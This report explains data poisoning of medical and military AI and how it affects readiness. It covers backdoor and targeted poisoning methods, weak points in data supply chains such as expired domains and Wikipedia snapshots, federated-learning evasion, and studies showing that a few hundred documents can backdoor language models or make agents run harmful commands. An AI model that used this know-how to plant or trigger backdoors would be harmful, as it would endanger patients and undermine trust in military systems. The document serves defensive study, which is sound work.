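# Data poisoning of medical and military AI and its effect on readiness

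## What are data poisoning and readiness?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from or consults, so that its outputs become wrong. The attacker may not need access to the system itself, since planting false records in the data it uses can be enough. Readiness is a military term for a force's ability to carry out its assigned missions when called on. Poisoning can affect readiness because hospitals and armed forces now use AI to read scans, write clinical notes and sort imagery. A commander or hospital manager who trusts a corrupted output may believe that people and equipment are in better shape than they are.

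### How a model learns, and what it reads at work

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. Nobody sets these by hand. In supervised learning, the usual arrangement for a system that sorts images or records into classes, developers collect training data: examples paired with the right answers, such as chest X-rays with a radiologist's diagnosis. A training program then adjusts the parameters until the model's answers come as close as possible to the answers in the data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the standard formula roughly like this:

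Θ* = the Θ that minimises Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ )

F is the model, Θ its parameters, xᵢ an example and zᵢ its label. The loss, L, measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The formula includes no check on whether a label is true, so if someone has relabelled tumours as healthy tissue, training selects the parameters that best reproduce the false labels.

Training also tends to happen more than once. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) explains that language models learn first from huge and only partly curated collections of internet text, then from much smaller sets of model answers, then from human ratings, and that false data could enter at any of these stages. In federated learning, several institutions train one model together. Each keeps its own data and shares only updates to the model's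 parameters, so no partner can inspect the records behind another's contribution.

A deployed model continues to take in operational data, such as a patient's record, a feed from a heart monitor or video from a drone. Many language-model systems also use retrieval, which means they look up documents when asked a question and give them to the model as material for its answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that retrieval lets an operator change the information available to a system without retraining it. An intruder who can edit the documents can do the same.

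Sources disagree about whether that last case counts as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks during training and put tampering with retrieved material under other headings. Hershkovitz's opening definition also includes the "upstream knowledge repositories" that systems consult. The wider definition is more useful for hospitals and military forces, because a false allergy entry can hurt a patient if an AI tool reads it, even if no model was trained on it.

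### Availability poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Availability poisoning makes a model perform worse overall. If someone scrambled the labels in a hospital's archive of chest X-rays, a model trained on the archive would miss pneumonia in some patients and report it in healthy ones, with no pattern to the errors. A military equivalent would be a drone-video program that confuses tanks, trucks and tractors so often that analysts stop using it. The oldest known poisoning attacks were of this type. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to 2006, when researchers misled software that learned to recognise computer worms. They add that ordinary performance measures usually reveal such an attack because accuracy falls so far.

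Targeted poisoning makes a model wrong about chosen cases or groups and leaves its performance on the rest intact. A poisoned program for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies widely between patients, might recommend too much for people over eighty and the correct amount for everyone else. A poisoned model that sorts ships in satellite images might report one class of landing craft as ferries but classify other ships correctly. Because few images show that class, the model's average accuracy would barely change. In an intelligence example from Hershkovitz, a program that flags online radicalisation works normally for most people but consistently marks posts from one ethnic or religious minority as high-risk.

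A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input. A backdoored scan reader might find every tumour except in images that carry a certain mark. Hershkovitz gives the military-style example of a security camera that classes any person, vehicle or drone bearing a certain symbol as a "safe object". Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures, both of which an attacker wants to be high. The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

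To use a backdoor, the attacker must control both the training data and the later inputs, which no other attack in the literature requires, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Someone has to plant the fault and then, perhaps years later, get the trigger in front of the sensor. For the scan reader, that means getting access to images inside a hospital, while for the camera a sticker on a truck may be enough. This is one reason to think backdoors suit military targets better than medical ones.

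### Two stop signs

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, which means altering an input to fool a model whose training was sound. In two well-known experiments from 2017, stickers on a stop sign made a model report a speed limit, which adds to the confusion.

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues tested how a dishonest contractor could poison a model while training it for a customer. They used a standard image-recognition network and 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added pictures of signs with a small sticker and a false label to the training data. They did this with three different stickers, and each time the network classed more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. The three poisoned networks' average accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained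 network. A customer who checked only the average would have accepted any of them, but might have hesitated after checking each class. With one of the stickers, accuracy on plain speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%.

The sticker alone has little effect on an unpoisoned network. In a variant where the attacker wanted any wrong answer, the unpoisoned network still classified 82.0% of marked signs correctly, compared with 1.3% for the poisoned network. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign near their office after putting a sticker on it, and the poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

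Part of the fault remained after retraining. When researchers retrained the final layers of a poisoned network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the network scored 74.9% on plain signs and 61.6% on marked ones. A comparison network, built from an unpoisoned one, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. These are laboratory results, and they assume the attacker has full control of the training, which is the strongest possible position.

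Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked an image classifier without tampering with its training. They built a classifier of American road signs that was 91% accurate on its test set, then calculated a pattern of black and white stickers to make it misread a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". On a real stop sign, the stickers caused this error in 100% of the still images, taken from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the video frames from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier recognised every stop sign without stickers.

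For this attack, the team knew the classifier's internal parameters and cropped each picture by hand to match the images they had used to design the stickers. With looser cropping, the share of pictures that produced the intended wrong answer fell to about 70%.

The two attacks differ in the order of events. Eykholt and colleagues started with a finished model and searched for stickers that would fool it. Gu and colleagues chose a sticker first and trained the model to respond to it; they remark in a footnote that the rival attack "assumes an honest network". Retraining from scratch on clean data would repair the backdoored model, but it would do nothing against the evasion attack, because that model's training data was already clean.

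### Drift and honest error

A model can also lose accuracy without an attack because the world has changed since it was trained, which is called drift. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images look slightly different, or snow might cover a region that the training data showed only in summer. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, treats drift and maliciously modified data as separate risks in guidance it wrote with the FBI and allied agencies.

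However, retraining a model on new data, the usual remedy for drift, can expose it to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants that retrain on data from daily operation to keep up with gradual change. An attacker who feeds false sensor signals into that data can teach a detector to ignore a real attack later.

AI systems also make unintentional errors because of poor data, design or supervision. In 2025 Susan Orsega, a senior US defence health official, described a cancer-care tool that often gave unsafe or irrelevant recommendations. She blamed weak oversight, and the account in the Military Health System's *Harnessing the power of AI governance for warfighter readiness* mentions no attacker. In 2024 more than 200 clinicians and analysts tested three popular language models as note summarisers and medical advisers, and recorded over 800 findings of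 potential bias or vulnerability, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine*. Because such faults are common, a wrong output on its own is weak evidence of poisoning.

| Cause | Attacker? | Where the fault lies | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Yes | In the data the system learned from or consults | Restore the data; retrain if the model learned from it |
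| Evasion | Yes | In the altered input, and the model's sensitivity to it | Make the model harder to fool; check by other means |
| Drift | No | In the gap between old training data and the present | Retrain on recent data |
| Honest error | No | In the original data, design or supervision | Correct the design or the data; supervise better |

Telling these apart after the fact depends heavily on provenance, a record of where data came from and who has changed it.

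### Readiness and medical readiness

The US Department of Defense defines readiness as the "ability of military forces to fight and meet the demands of assigned missions". Herrera (2020) quotes that wording in *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness*, a briefing for the US Congress, and adds that officials and legislators still argue over what it means. An older version in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCS Guide to the Chairman's Readiness System* ties the same ability to the National Military Strategy instead of assigned missions.

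The argument over what counts as readiness is partly about time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Readiness* points out that the Defense Department's 2017 budget request favoured new equipment for future years, while its 2018 request favoured immediate training and maintenance. The department justified both as readiness. Another official usage is broader and includes industry. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Strategic Readiness Components* (2023), "sustainment readiness" covers how well the nation can keep supplying forces, equipment and munitions until operations end, including how fast it can replace losses. By that definition, a corrupted parts forecast is a readiness problem even if every soldier is fit and trained.

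One half of medical readiness is whether troops are medically fit to deploy. The Military Health System's *Health Readiness Support* describes "individual medical readiness" as a way to assess a service member, or a larger group, against set measures of health and fitness, and commanders monitor the results constantly. The Department of Defense's *Individual Medical Readiness Program* (2022) sets a goal of at least 90% medically ready in each service, with no more than 15% of the active force and 25% of the reserve only partially ready. These percentages are calculated from records, so false records could change them without any change in the troops' health.

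The other half is whether medical staff and supplies are ready to support the troops. Surgeons who spend peacetime on routine operations can lose the skills needed to treat battle injuries. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 6000.19* (2020) therefore makes a senior health official responsible for policy on maintaining "critical wartime medical skills" in military hospitals. The official must also review the system's ability to maintain those skills at least every two years.

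### What AI does in both fields

By January 2024 the US military's health service had counted more than 120 active AI projects. They included image processing for radiology, prediction in mental health and software that helps staff review clinical notes. The service has since invested in AI support for post-traumatic stress, suicide risk and brain injury.

AI has spread most visibly in clinical note-taking. The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) describes a tool that records a medical appointment and drafts the note. About 400 providers at four sites had access to it during a trial in late 2025, and the agency began introducing it in military hospitals and clinics worldwide in 2026. The agency says the tool saves time and makes conversations with patients warmer, but it gives no error rate for the notes.

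Fitness assessment is also coming to rely more on data. *Army leaders wary of ‘data fatigue’ as fitness management system rolls out* (Seck, 2026) reports that the US Army is introducing a system meant to give soldiers, leaders and performance staff "data-driven insights". False entries in such a system could mislead its users, whether the insights come from a learned model or a simple calculation.

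Hershkovitz lists intelligence analysis, surveillance and targeting among the military activities that AI now informs. Image models pick out vehicles, ships or buildings in more footage than analysts could watch, and other software helps staff decide which objects to consider as possible targets. Forces also use predictive models in maintenance and supply, to estimate which part will fail next and what a unit will need and when.

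In all of these uses, poisoning harms readiness only if the system's output is wrong and someone relies on it. A backdoor whose trigger never appears produces no wrong output. A false line in a draft note does little damage if the doctor deletes it, and the Defense Health Agency requires the provider to review and sign every note. It is less clear how much protection this gives, because the tool's main attraction is that the provider no longer has to take notes during the appointment, so the review may only involve comparing a fluent draft with memory. Once signed, the note becomes a permanent part of the patient's electronic record and follows a departing service member to the Department of Veterans Affairs, where other clinicians will take it as fact.

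## Where can false data enter health and defence AI?

False data can enter an AI system wherever someone can write to the material it learns from or reads. Even a patient can add data to a clinical note-taker, because the patient's words end up in the record. The table follows data through a system's life, from the public collections general models learn from to the feeds a deployed system reads. Arrangements vary between organisations, so the entries describe common practice.

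| Stage | Who can normally write to it | Who checks it | How long a corruption lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Anyone who edits a wiki or owns a listed website | Volunteer editors and maintainers, often only before publication | Indefinitely in saved copies; in a model, until developers retrain it without the bad data |
| Bought or shared data | The supplier, its sources, partner institutions | The supplier; the buyer, if it tests on arrival | Until the buyer removes the data and retrains |
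| Labels | Hired annotators, clinicians, military analysts | A second annotator or a reviewer who samples the work | Until someone corrects the labels and retrains |
| Pretrained models | The developer and whoever controls the download site | The developer; few users can | Until the user replaces the model; fine-tuning may not remove it |
| Fine-tuning data | Local staff and contractors | The team doing the fine-tuning | Until the team returns to the earlier model and repeats the work with clean data |
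| User feedback | Every user whose ratings or corrections the developer collects | The developer, often with automatic filters | Until retraining, if the developer trained on it |
| Retrieval sources | Anyone with editing rights to the documents or records | The owners of the documents | Until someone corrects or removes the document |
| Live feeds | Equipment operators, patients and, in war, the opponent | Operators, sometimes with a second sensor | Usually while the false feed runs; longer if the system stores it |

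The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) urges policymakers to consider all the data in the AI data supply chain, and names both drug discovery and chatbots as uses whose data needs protection.

### Public collections

Hundreds of papers have shown how poisoned examples affect a model, but most assumed that an attacker could get the examples into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on ten widely used datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

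The maintainers of some image collections, such as LAION-400M, publish only web addresses and captions to avoid storage costs and copyright trouble. Each user then downloads the images from those addresses. When a web domain expires, whoever buys it controls what later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that controlling at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar collection, would have cost no more than $60 a year at 2023 prices. Earlier poisoning experiments had succeeded with smaller shares. To find out whether people still downloaded such collections, the team bought six expired domains per collection and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

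Wikipedia had a different weakness in the copies of its whole text that it publishes twice a month, which developers use to train models. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes or hours, but a copy made before the correction keeps the false text permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have used the predictable copying schedule to place false edits in 6.5% of English articles. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and multilingual models often depend on Wikipedia more heavily. These estimates don't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would almost certainly have managed less.

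This study showed that an attack was feasible and cheap, but the team did not poison any data. They edited no Wikipedia articles, and the domains they bought returned only an error message. They also searched two image collections for signs that someone else had already used the expired-domain method. The one domain that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. Hershkovitz wrongly lists "Wikipedia and LAION attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases.

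The team warned the maintainers of all ten collections. Six collections then added hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the picture, and the team added a fingerprint check to the most popular download program. The check can reject many usable pictures. When the team downloaded an older collection of 3.3 million pictures again, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A strict user would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although most had probably undergone only harmless changes such as resizing. Fingerprints also help only if users compare them. Two collections of faces already had fingerprints, but for each collection only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

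For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. In 2025 the NSA was still advising collectors such as Wikipedia to randomise or lengthen the process. It also repeated the $60 figure and listed LAION-2B as vulnerable, although the collection's maintainers had published fingerprints by then. The prices are best treated as historical figures. Anyone who doesn't check the fingerprints is still vulnerable, and three large collections that appeared after the first version of the study had none to check.

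### Bought data and hired labellers

Hershkovitz points out that a data broker, or a company that sells synthetic data, can pass the same fault to many customers at once. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) released with agencies from seven other countries, advises buyers to hold outside data on an isolated system and test it before moving it any further. It also explains that a matching fingerprint proves only that the buyer has what the supplier published, so the fingerprint will still match if someone corrupted the data before publication.

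Labels are a separate target because the people who write them are often not the people who collected the data. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the simple example of a data collector working for a foreign intelligence agency who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as "passenger jet". A model trained on that picture tends to repeat the error. Lohn thinks this kind of swap may be too easy to detect, since any reviewer can see what is in the picture. Medical labels lack that safeguard, because a reviewer without radiology training cannot tell whether "no tumour" is right, and trained radiologists sometimes disagree in good faith.

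Many civilian projects hire annotators through crowdwork sites. Hershkovitz cites research on one of them, Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which 25–35% of responses looked unreliable, and infers that a coordinated 3–5% of annotators could significantly change a model's behaviour. However, the research measured insincere and careless answers, and the 3–5% figure is only an inference. With so many unreliable responses, a saboteur would probably be hard to tell apart from a careless worker. Classified imagery cannot go to such sites, so cleared analysts and contractors do the military labelling, and they are fewer and easier to trace.

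### Pretrained models and fine-tuning

Few hospitals or armed forces train a large model from scratch. The rest take a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a broad collection of data, and fine-tune it for their own task. Lohn illustrated this dependence with a hypothetical language system built on a model from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and data made by others. Almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face. Its code depended on libraries from Google and Facebook, and a Microsoft site hosted much of the code. Lohn judged it "virtually impossible" for a developer to work out who had shaped every component.

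Poison is harder to find in a model than in a data set, because a reviewer can look through pictures and labels, whereas a model is a file of numbers. Its supplier may not release the training data, or may release a clean set that differs from the one it used. An attacker can also change the numbers directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that edits to fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a network, could plant a hidden fault in a capable AI agent. Such tampering involves no false data, but it leaves anyone who downloads the file with the same problem. The paper also reports that the most advanced AI agents could detect the edits, so users may soon have a practical way to inspect what they download.

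Attackers can also exploit the download step. Hershkovitz describes attackers who upload models under names almost identical to trusted ones. In 2021 Lohn found that machine-learning libraries generally did not check the fingerprints of downloaded files, and that those that did often used MD5, a method that had been broken for 15 years.

Fewer people see the data used for fine-tuning, and each example may affect the model more. Poisoning can do more than cause wrong answers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned data sets and saved model files can make coding agents run malicious programs. A model fine-tuned only on clean data may still inherit a fault from the original model, as the road-sign network did when researchers retrained it on Swedish signs.

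### Feedback, retrieval and live feeds

Users may be able to influence a system once it is in use, because some developers collect their ratings and corrections and train the next version on them. The NSA wants developers to protect this feedback as carefully as the original training data, and to retest the model whenever they add some. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, presents a hypothetical scenario in which an insider's dishonest ratings gradually bias a clinical language model's drug recommendations, and the bias looks like ordinary variation between doctors. Abtahi has medium confidence in this scenario.

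Retrieval sources are the easiest to repair, because a correction takes effect the next time the system looks up the document. But hospitals share health records, so a false allergy entry corrected at one hospital may survive in a copy at another. Developers also sometimes reuse retrieved documents as training data. Hershkovitz warns that any falsehood in them then becomes part of the model's parameters, and deleting the document no longer helps.

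Live medical feeds increasingly include data from patients themselves. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on medical AI, notes that telemedicine patients supply some of their own measurements and may have reasons to falsify them. A patient might want a false all-clear to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or might exaggerate to move up a surgical waiting list. The review also describes criminals breaking in through known flaws in hospital image archives or through old operating systems such as Windows XP.

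In war, the opponent controls much of what sensors record. A dummy tank that fools a deployed image classifier is ordinary deception, closer to evasion than to poisoning. But if analysts label the footage "tank" and add it to the training data, the dummy corrupts the next version of the model, even though the opponent never had access to a computer system. An opponent can also hide a new vehicle until a war starts, so the training data has no pictures of it. No integrity check would reveal this problem, because the data is incomplete but not false.

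### Why federated learning hides the source

Federated learning appeals to hospitals because patient records never leave the building. In each round, a central server sends out the current model and the partners return their updates, the changes they propose to its parameters. In the simplest version, the server applies the average:

Θ(new) = Θ(old) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / K

K is the number of partners and Δ₁ is the first partner's update. Suppose nine hospitals each propose raising a certain parameter by 1, and a tenth proposes lowering it by 8. The average change is +0.1. The result would be the same if all ten had proposed +0.1, so nobody can identify the tenth hospital from the finished model. One partner can nearly cancel the other nine because the formula doesn't limit the size of an update.

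A server that keeps the individual updates can look for unusual ones. However, an honest children's hospital will also send unusual updates because its patients differ from those of other hospitals, and the records that would show whether its updates are honest stay at the hospital. Hershkovitz adds that researchers have designed harmful updates that look statistically normal, and have split a backdoor among several partners so that no single partner's updates stand out.

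Privacy measures can remove even this check. The NSA suggests federated learning to limit access to sensitive data, and recommends combining it with secure multi-party computation, a form of cryptography that lets partners calculate a joint result without revealing their individual inputs. If the server receives only the total, it has no individual updates to examine. Abtahi finds that American and European privacy law can similarly restrict the comparisons across patients and institutions that would expose a poisoning campaign. In Abtahi's scenario of a shared pathology model, the fault goes unnoticed for an estimated period of more than a year. The attack is feasible in principle, since Chang and colleagues cite an experiment that poisoned federated models for detecting abnormalities in endoscopy images.

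### Hospitals and armed forces compared

A hospital's main weakness is that many people write to its records as part of their job. Abtahi lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators, and treats their routine access as the most likely way for false data to enter. Chang and colleagues see less danger from clinical staff, who they say can usually only query a finished model and control its inputs. They say those who can control training data are mainly cloud providers and criminals who break in.

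The effect of a technician's false entry depends on whether the model trains on the hospital's records. If the hospital buys a finished model that never trains on them, the entry can distort the model's output only for the patient concerned. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own archive, or sends records to the vendor for the next version, the entry becomes training data and can affect other patients.

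Some people already falsify records for money. Chang and colleagues cite a US prosecution of 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. A common fraud is billing for treatment the patient never received. A model trained on those bills would learn from treatments that never happened, even if the fraudster wasn't thinking about AI.

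Hospitals also share suppliers. Abtahi models a corrupted medical foundation model, a general model that vendors adapt for many clinical products, and supposes it would affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. Abtahi compares this to the attack on SolarWinds, a software company through which Russian hackers reached many American companies and government agencies. The range is an assumption about market structure, and nobody has observed such a case in medical AI.

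Armed forces give fewer people write access, vet them more strictly and keep important systems on separate networks, but they still rely on outside material. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* quotes Jennifer Swanson, then a deputy assistant secretary of the US Army. She did not think the Army's data was poisoned "now", but called any commercial language model that learns from the internet "poisoned today". She seems to have used the word loosely, to cover ordinary misinformation as well as sabotage. She thought the military could fix the language models by training them on verified military data inside a protected network. She was more worried about the algorithms that will inform battlefield decisions. The Army had asked roughly a hundred companies how to develop and update such systems securely, and hardly any had an answer.

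Training on verified data would be much more practical for some systems than others. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 500 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, for efficient training. No army is likely to have that much verified text, so a military language model will usually be a commercial or open model with some military fine-tuning, and will inherit whatever the original contained. A force's own recordings might, however, be enough to train a program that recognises radar signals.

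### Can an outsider corrupt a classified model?

Hershkovitz argues that a successful poisoning operation "does not always require breaching a classified system". This is true if the military itself brings the corrupted material into the system and the fault survives any later checks and training. The clearest example is a pretrained model, which staff copy onto the closed network and build on. Another example is open-source reports that analysts import for a retrieval system.

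Ordinary software offers a precedent for government and military users downloading unverified material from public sites. Lohn recounts how an undergraduate in 2016 published code packages under names that resembled popular ones. The packages infected 23 US government accounts and two US military accounts, though the systems were not classified and the packages were code rather than data.

The second condition is harder to meet. An outsider cannot see which version of a public collection the force used, what its staff filtered out or how the finished model behaves, and so cannot tell whether the planted fault survived. This hinders precise attacks most. Slanting a language model's account of a public dispute requires only public text, but making a classifier miss one type of landing craft is much harder if the force took the pictures itself and had cleared staff label them. A backdoor in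 the inherited model could still work, since a satellite or drone camera can pick up a trigger from outside the network.

Local checks block many attacks on the training data but offer less protection against a fault in an inherited model. Lohn proposed that the US government keep a repository of data, models and libraries that experts have evaluated, each with a score for how far users can trust it. Even a simple list of file fingerprints would let a military buyer confirm that a file had not changed in transit, although it would not reveal a fault that was there from the start. The NSA asks model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but a developer who was unaware of the poisoning could honestly sign that certificate for a poisoned model.

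The strongest protection is to train a model from scratch on recordings that the force made and labelled itself. An outsider then has no file or public collection to corrupt, but the opponent's decoys can still appear in the recordings, and a cleared employee can still add false labels.

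## How can a little false data change a model and escape testing?

Even when false data passes every check, the accurate data in the same training run can counteract its effect. A very small amount of false data can still change the model if the accurate data provides little information about the same input feature. The change can then go unnoticed because the usual test measures average performance on ordinary cases.

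### Two problems, one inside the other

Researchers usually describe poisoning as a pair of optimisation problems. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of attacks on machine learning, and *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) both do so. With the symbols used earlier for training, the pair looks like this:

Attacker: choose P to maximise A(T; Θ*)

Training: Θ* = the Θ that minimises Σ L( F(x; Θ), z ) over every example (x, z) in D and P

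D is the honest data, and P is the attacker's limited number of false examples. The training line is the ordinary formula from *BadNets*, except that the sum runs over both sets. It produces the parameters Θ*, which the attacker does not edit directly. A measures how well those parameters serve the attacker's aim, and T is the set of cases whose results matter to the attacker.

The types of poisoning differ in their choice of T and A. In availability poisoning, T is a fair sample of all cases and A is the model's error. In targeted poisoning, T contains only the chosen cases or group. For a backdoor, T consists of inputs that carry the trigger, and A rises as the model gives the attacker's preferred answer more often.

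The attacker's problem is hard to solve exactly, because the attacker has to train a model on each candidate P to judge it. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks worked on simple models whose training has an exact solution. For neural networks, researchers approximate the training with a few steps. The formulation in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the model and any defence, so it describes a worst case. But an attacker can do well without solving the problem. Gu and colleagues put stickers on pictures of road signs and gave the pictures false labels, which the model then learned in training.

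### Why rare features are easiest to corrupt

A simplified calculation shows where false examples have the most influence. Suppose n honest examples share some feature and all carry the correct label, and an attacker adds m examples with the same feature and a false label. If the model has nothing else to go on, the probability of the false label that minimises the training error is the false examples' share of the group:

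m / (n + m)

A hospital archive might hold 10,000 correctly labelled scans of a common condition and ten of a rare tumour. Adding twenty falsely labelled scans of the common condition would raise the model's estimated probability of the false label by 0.2 percentage points. Adding twenty falsely labelled scans of the rare tumour would raise it to 67%, because they would outnumber the correctly labelled ones. A real network shares parameters between similar conditions, so correctly labelled scans of other tumours would reduce the error somewhat, but the effect on the rare tumour would still be much larger.

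Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved a more general version for a family of simple classifiers. A backdoor does the most damage when its trigger lies along a direction in which the honest data vary least, because the classifier "has little signal there to resist the perturbation". A feature that almost never occurs in the honest data is one example, since it hardly varies across them. The team found the same pattern in a standard image-recognition network, which the proof does not cover.

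A trigger is the extreme case, since the attacker can choose a feature that no honest example has. Then n is zero, and the formula gives the false label a probability of 100% after one false example. Real models need more than one because training changes the parameters in small steps, so the feature has to appear repeatedly before the model responds to it. The number of examples needed has to be found by experiment.

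### 250 documents

The best-known study of this question is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the team gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated each run three times. This produced 72 models, including some at the two smaller sizes that trained on half or double the usual text.

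The poisoned documents trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by how much less predictable the trigger made the model's text. A rise of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text. Models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200 after seeing 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, but the same 250 documents were enough to poison either one. They made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smaller model's. Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment, because a larger collection gives an attacker more places to add the 250 documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which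 would have made larger models harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the result.

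The experiment has three important limits. Gibberish is easy to learn and of little use to most attackers. The largest model was small by commercial standards. The team did not give the gibberish models the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and in the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Does the fault survive later training?

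Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could plant a harder behaviour that survives later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The poisoned text was designed to make the agent run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the original text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests containing one type of trigger, but on only 10.5% of those containing another type.

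Poison at 0.1% of that collection is roughly 500,000 documents, a very large number for an attacker to plant. When the team reduced it to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the less effective trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison gave a lower rate, 0.8%, so the exact values are unreliable. They do suggest that 250 documents is not a universal threshold, since ten times as many produced a much weaker backdoor when the behaviour was more complicated and the model went through realistic later training.

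Evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the more effective trigger succeeded on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) and also found larger ones more susceptible. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found a weaker lasting effect in larger models. Its poison had no trigger and made models favour one of two named entities. After later training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the slant, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

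The difference may arise because later training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general slant. That training is unlikely to include the trigger, so nothing in it directly counters a backdoor.

### Number or proportion?

Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure poisoning by the number of false examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion. In its 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of false examples, not their share of the training data, determined whether a model learned a backdoor, although none did with fewer than 750 examples.

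Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned models on text that made them admire a chosen person, country or religion. When 40% of the examples were poisoned, 2,000 poisoned examples worked as well as 4,000. This is only one comparison, and the numbers differ only by a factor of two. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that also suggests proportion matters. In that experiment, replacing a quarter of the poisoned data with clean data almost removed a similar effect.

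A reader's comment on the post by Draganov and colleagues points out that poison that shifts behaviour broadly has to overcome every clean example of the normal behaviour, whereas clean examples without the trigger don't counteract a backdoor. The formula for rare features gives the same result. For a broad shift, n grows with the honest data, so an attacker must increase m in proportion to get the same effect. For a trigger that never occurs in honest data, n stays at zero however much honest data the developer adds.

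On this account, the success of availability poisoning should depend on the proportion of the data that is poisoned, and the success of a backdoor on the number of poisoned examples. Targeted poisoning should fall in between, because it depends on the number of honest examples from the targeted group. Clarke and colleagues also cite an exception, a backdoor in human preference ratings that failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

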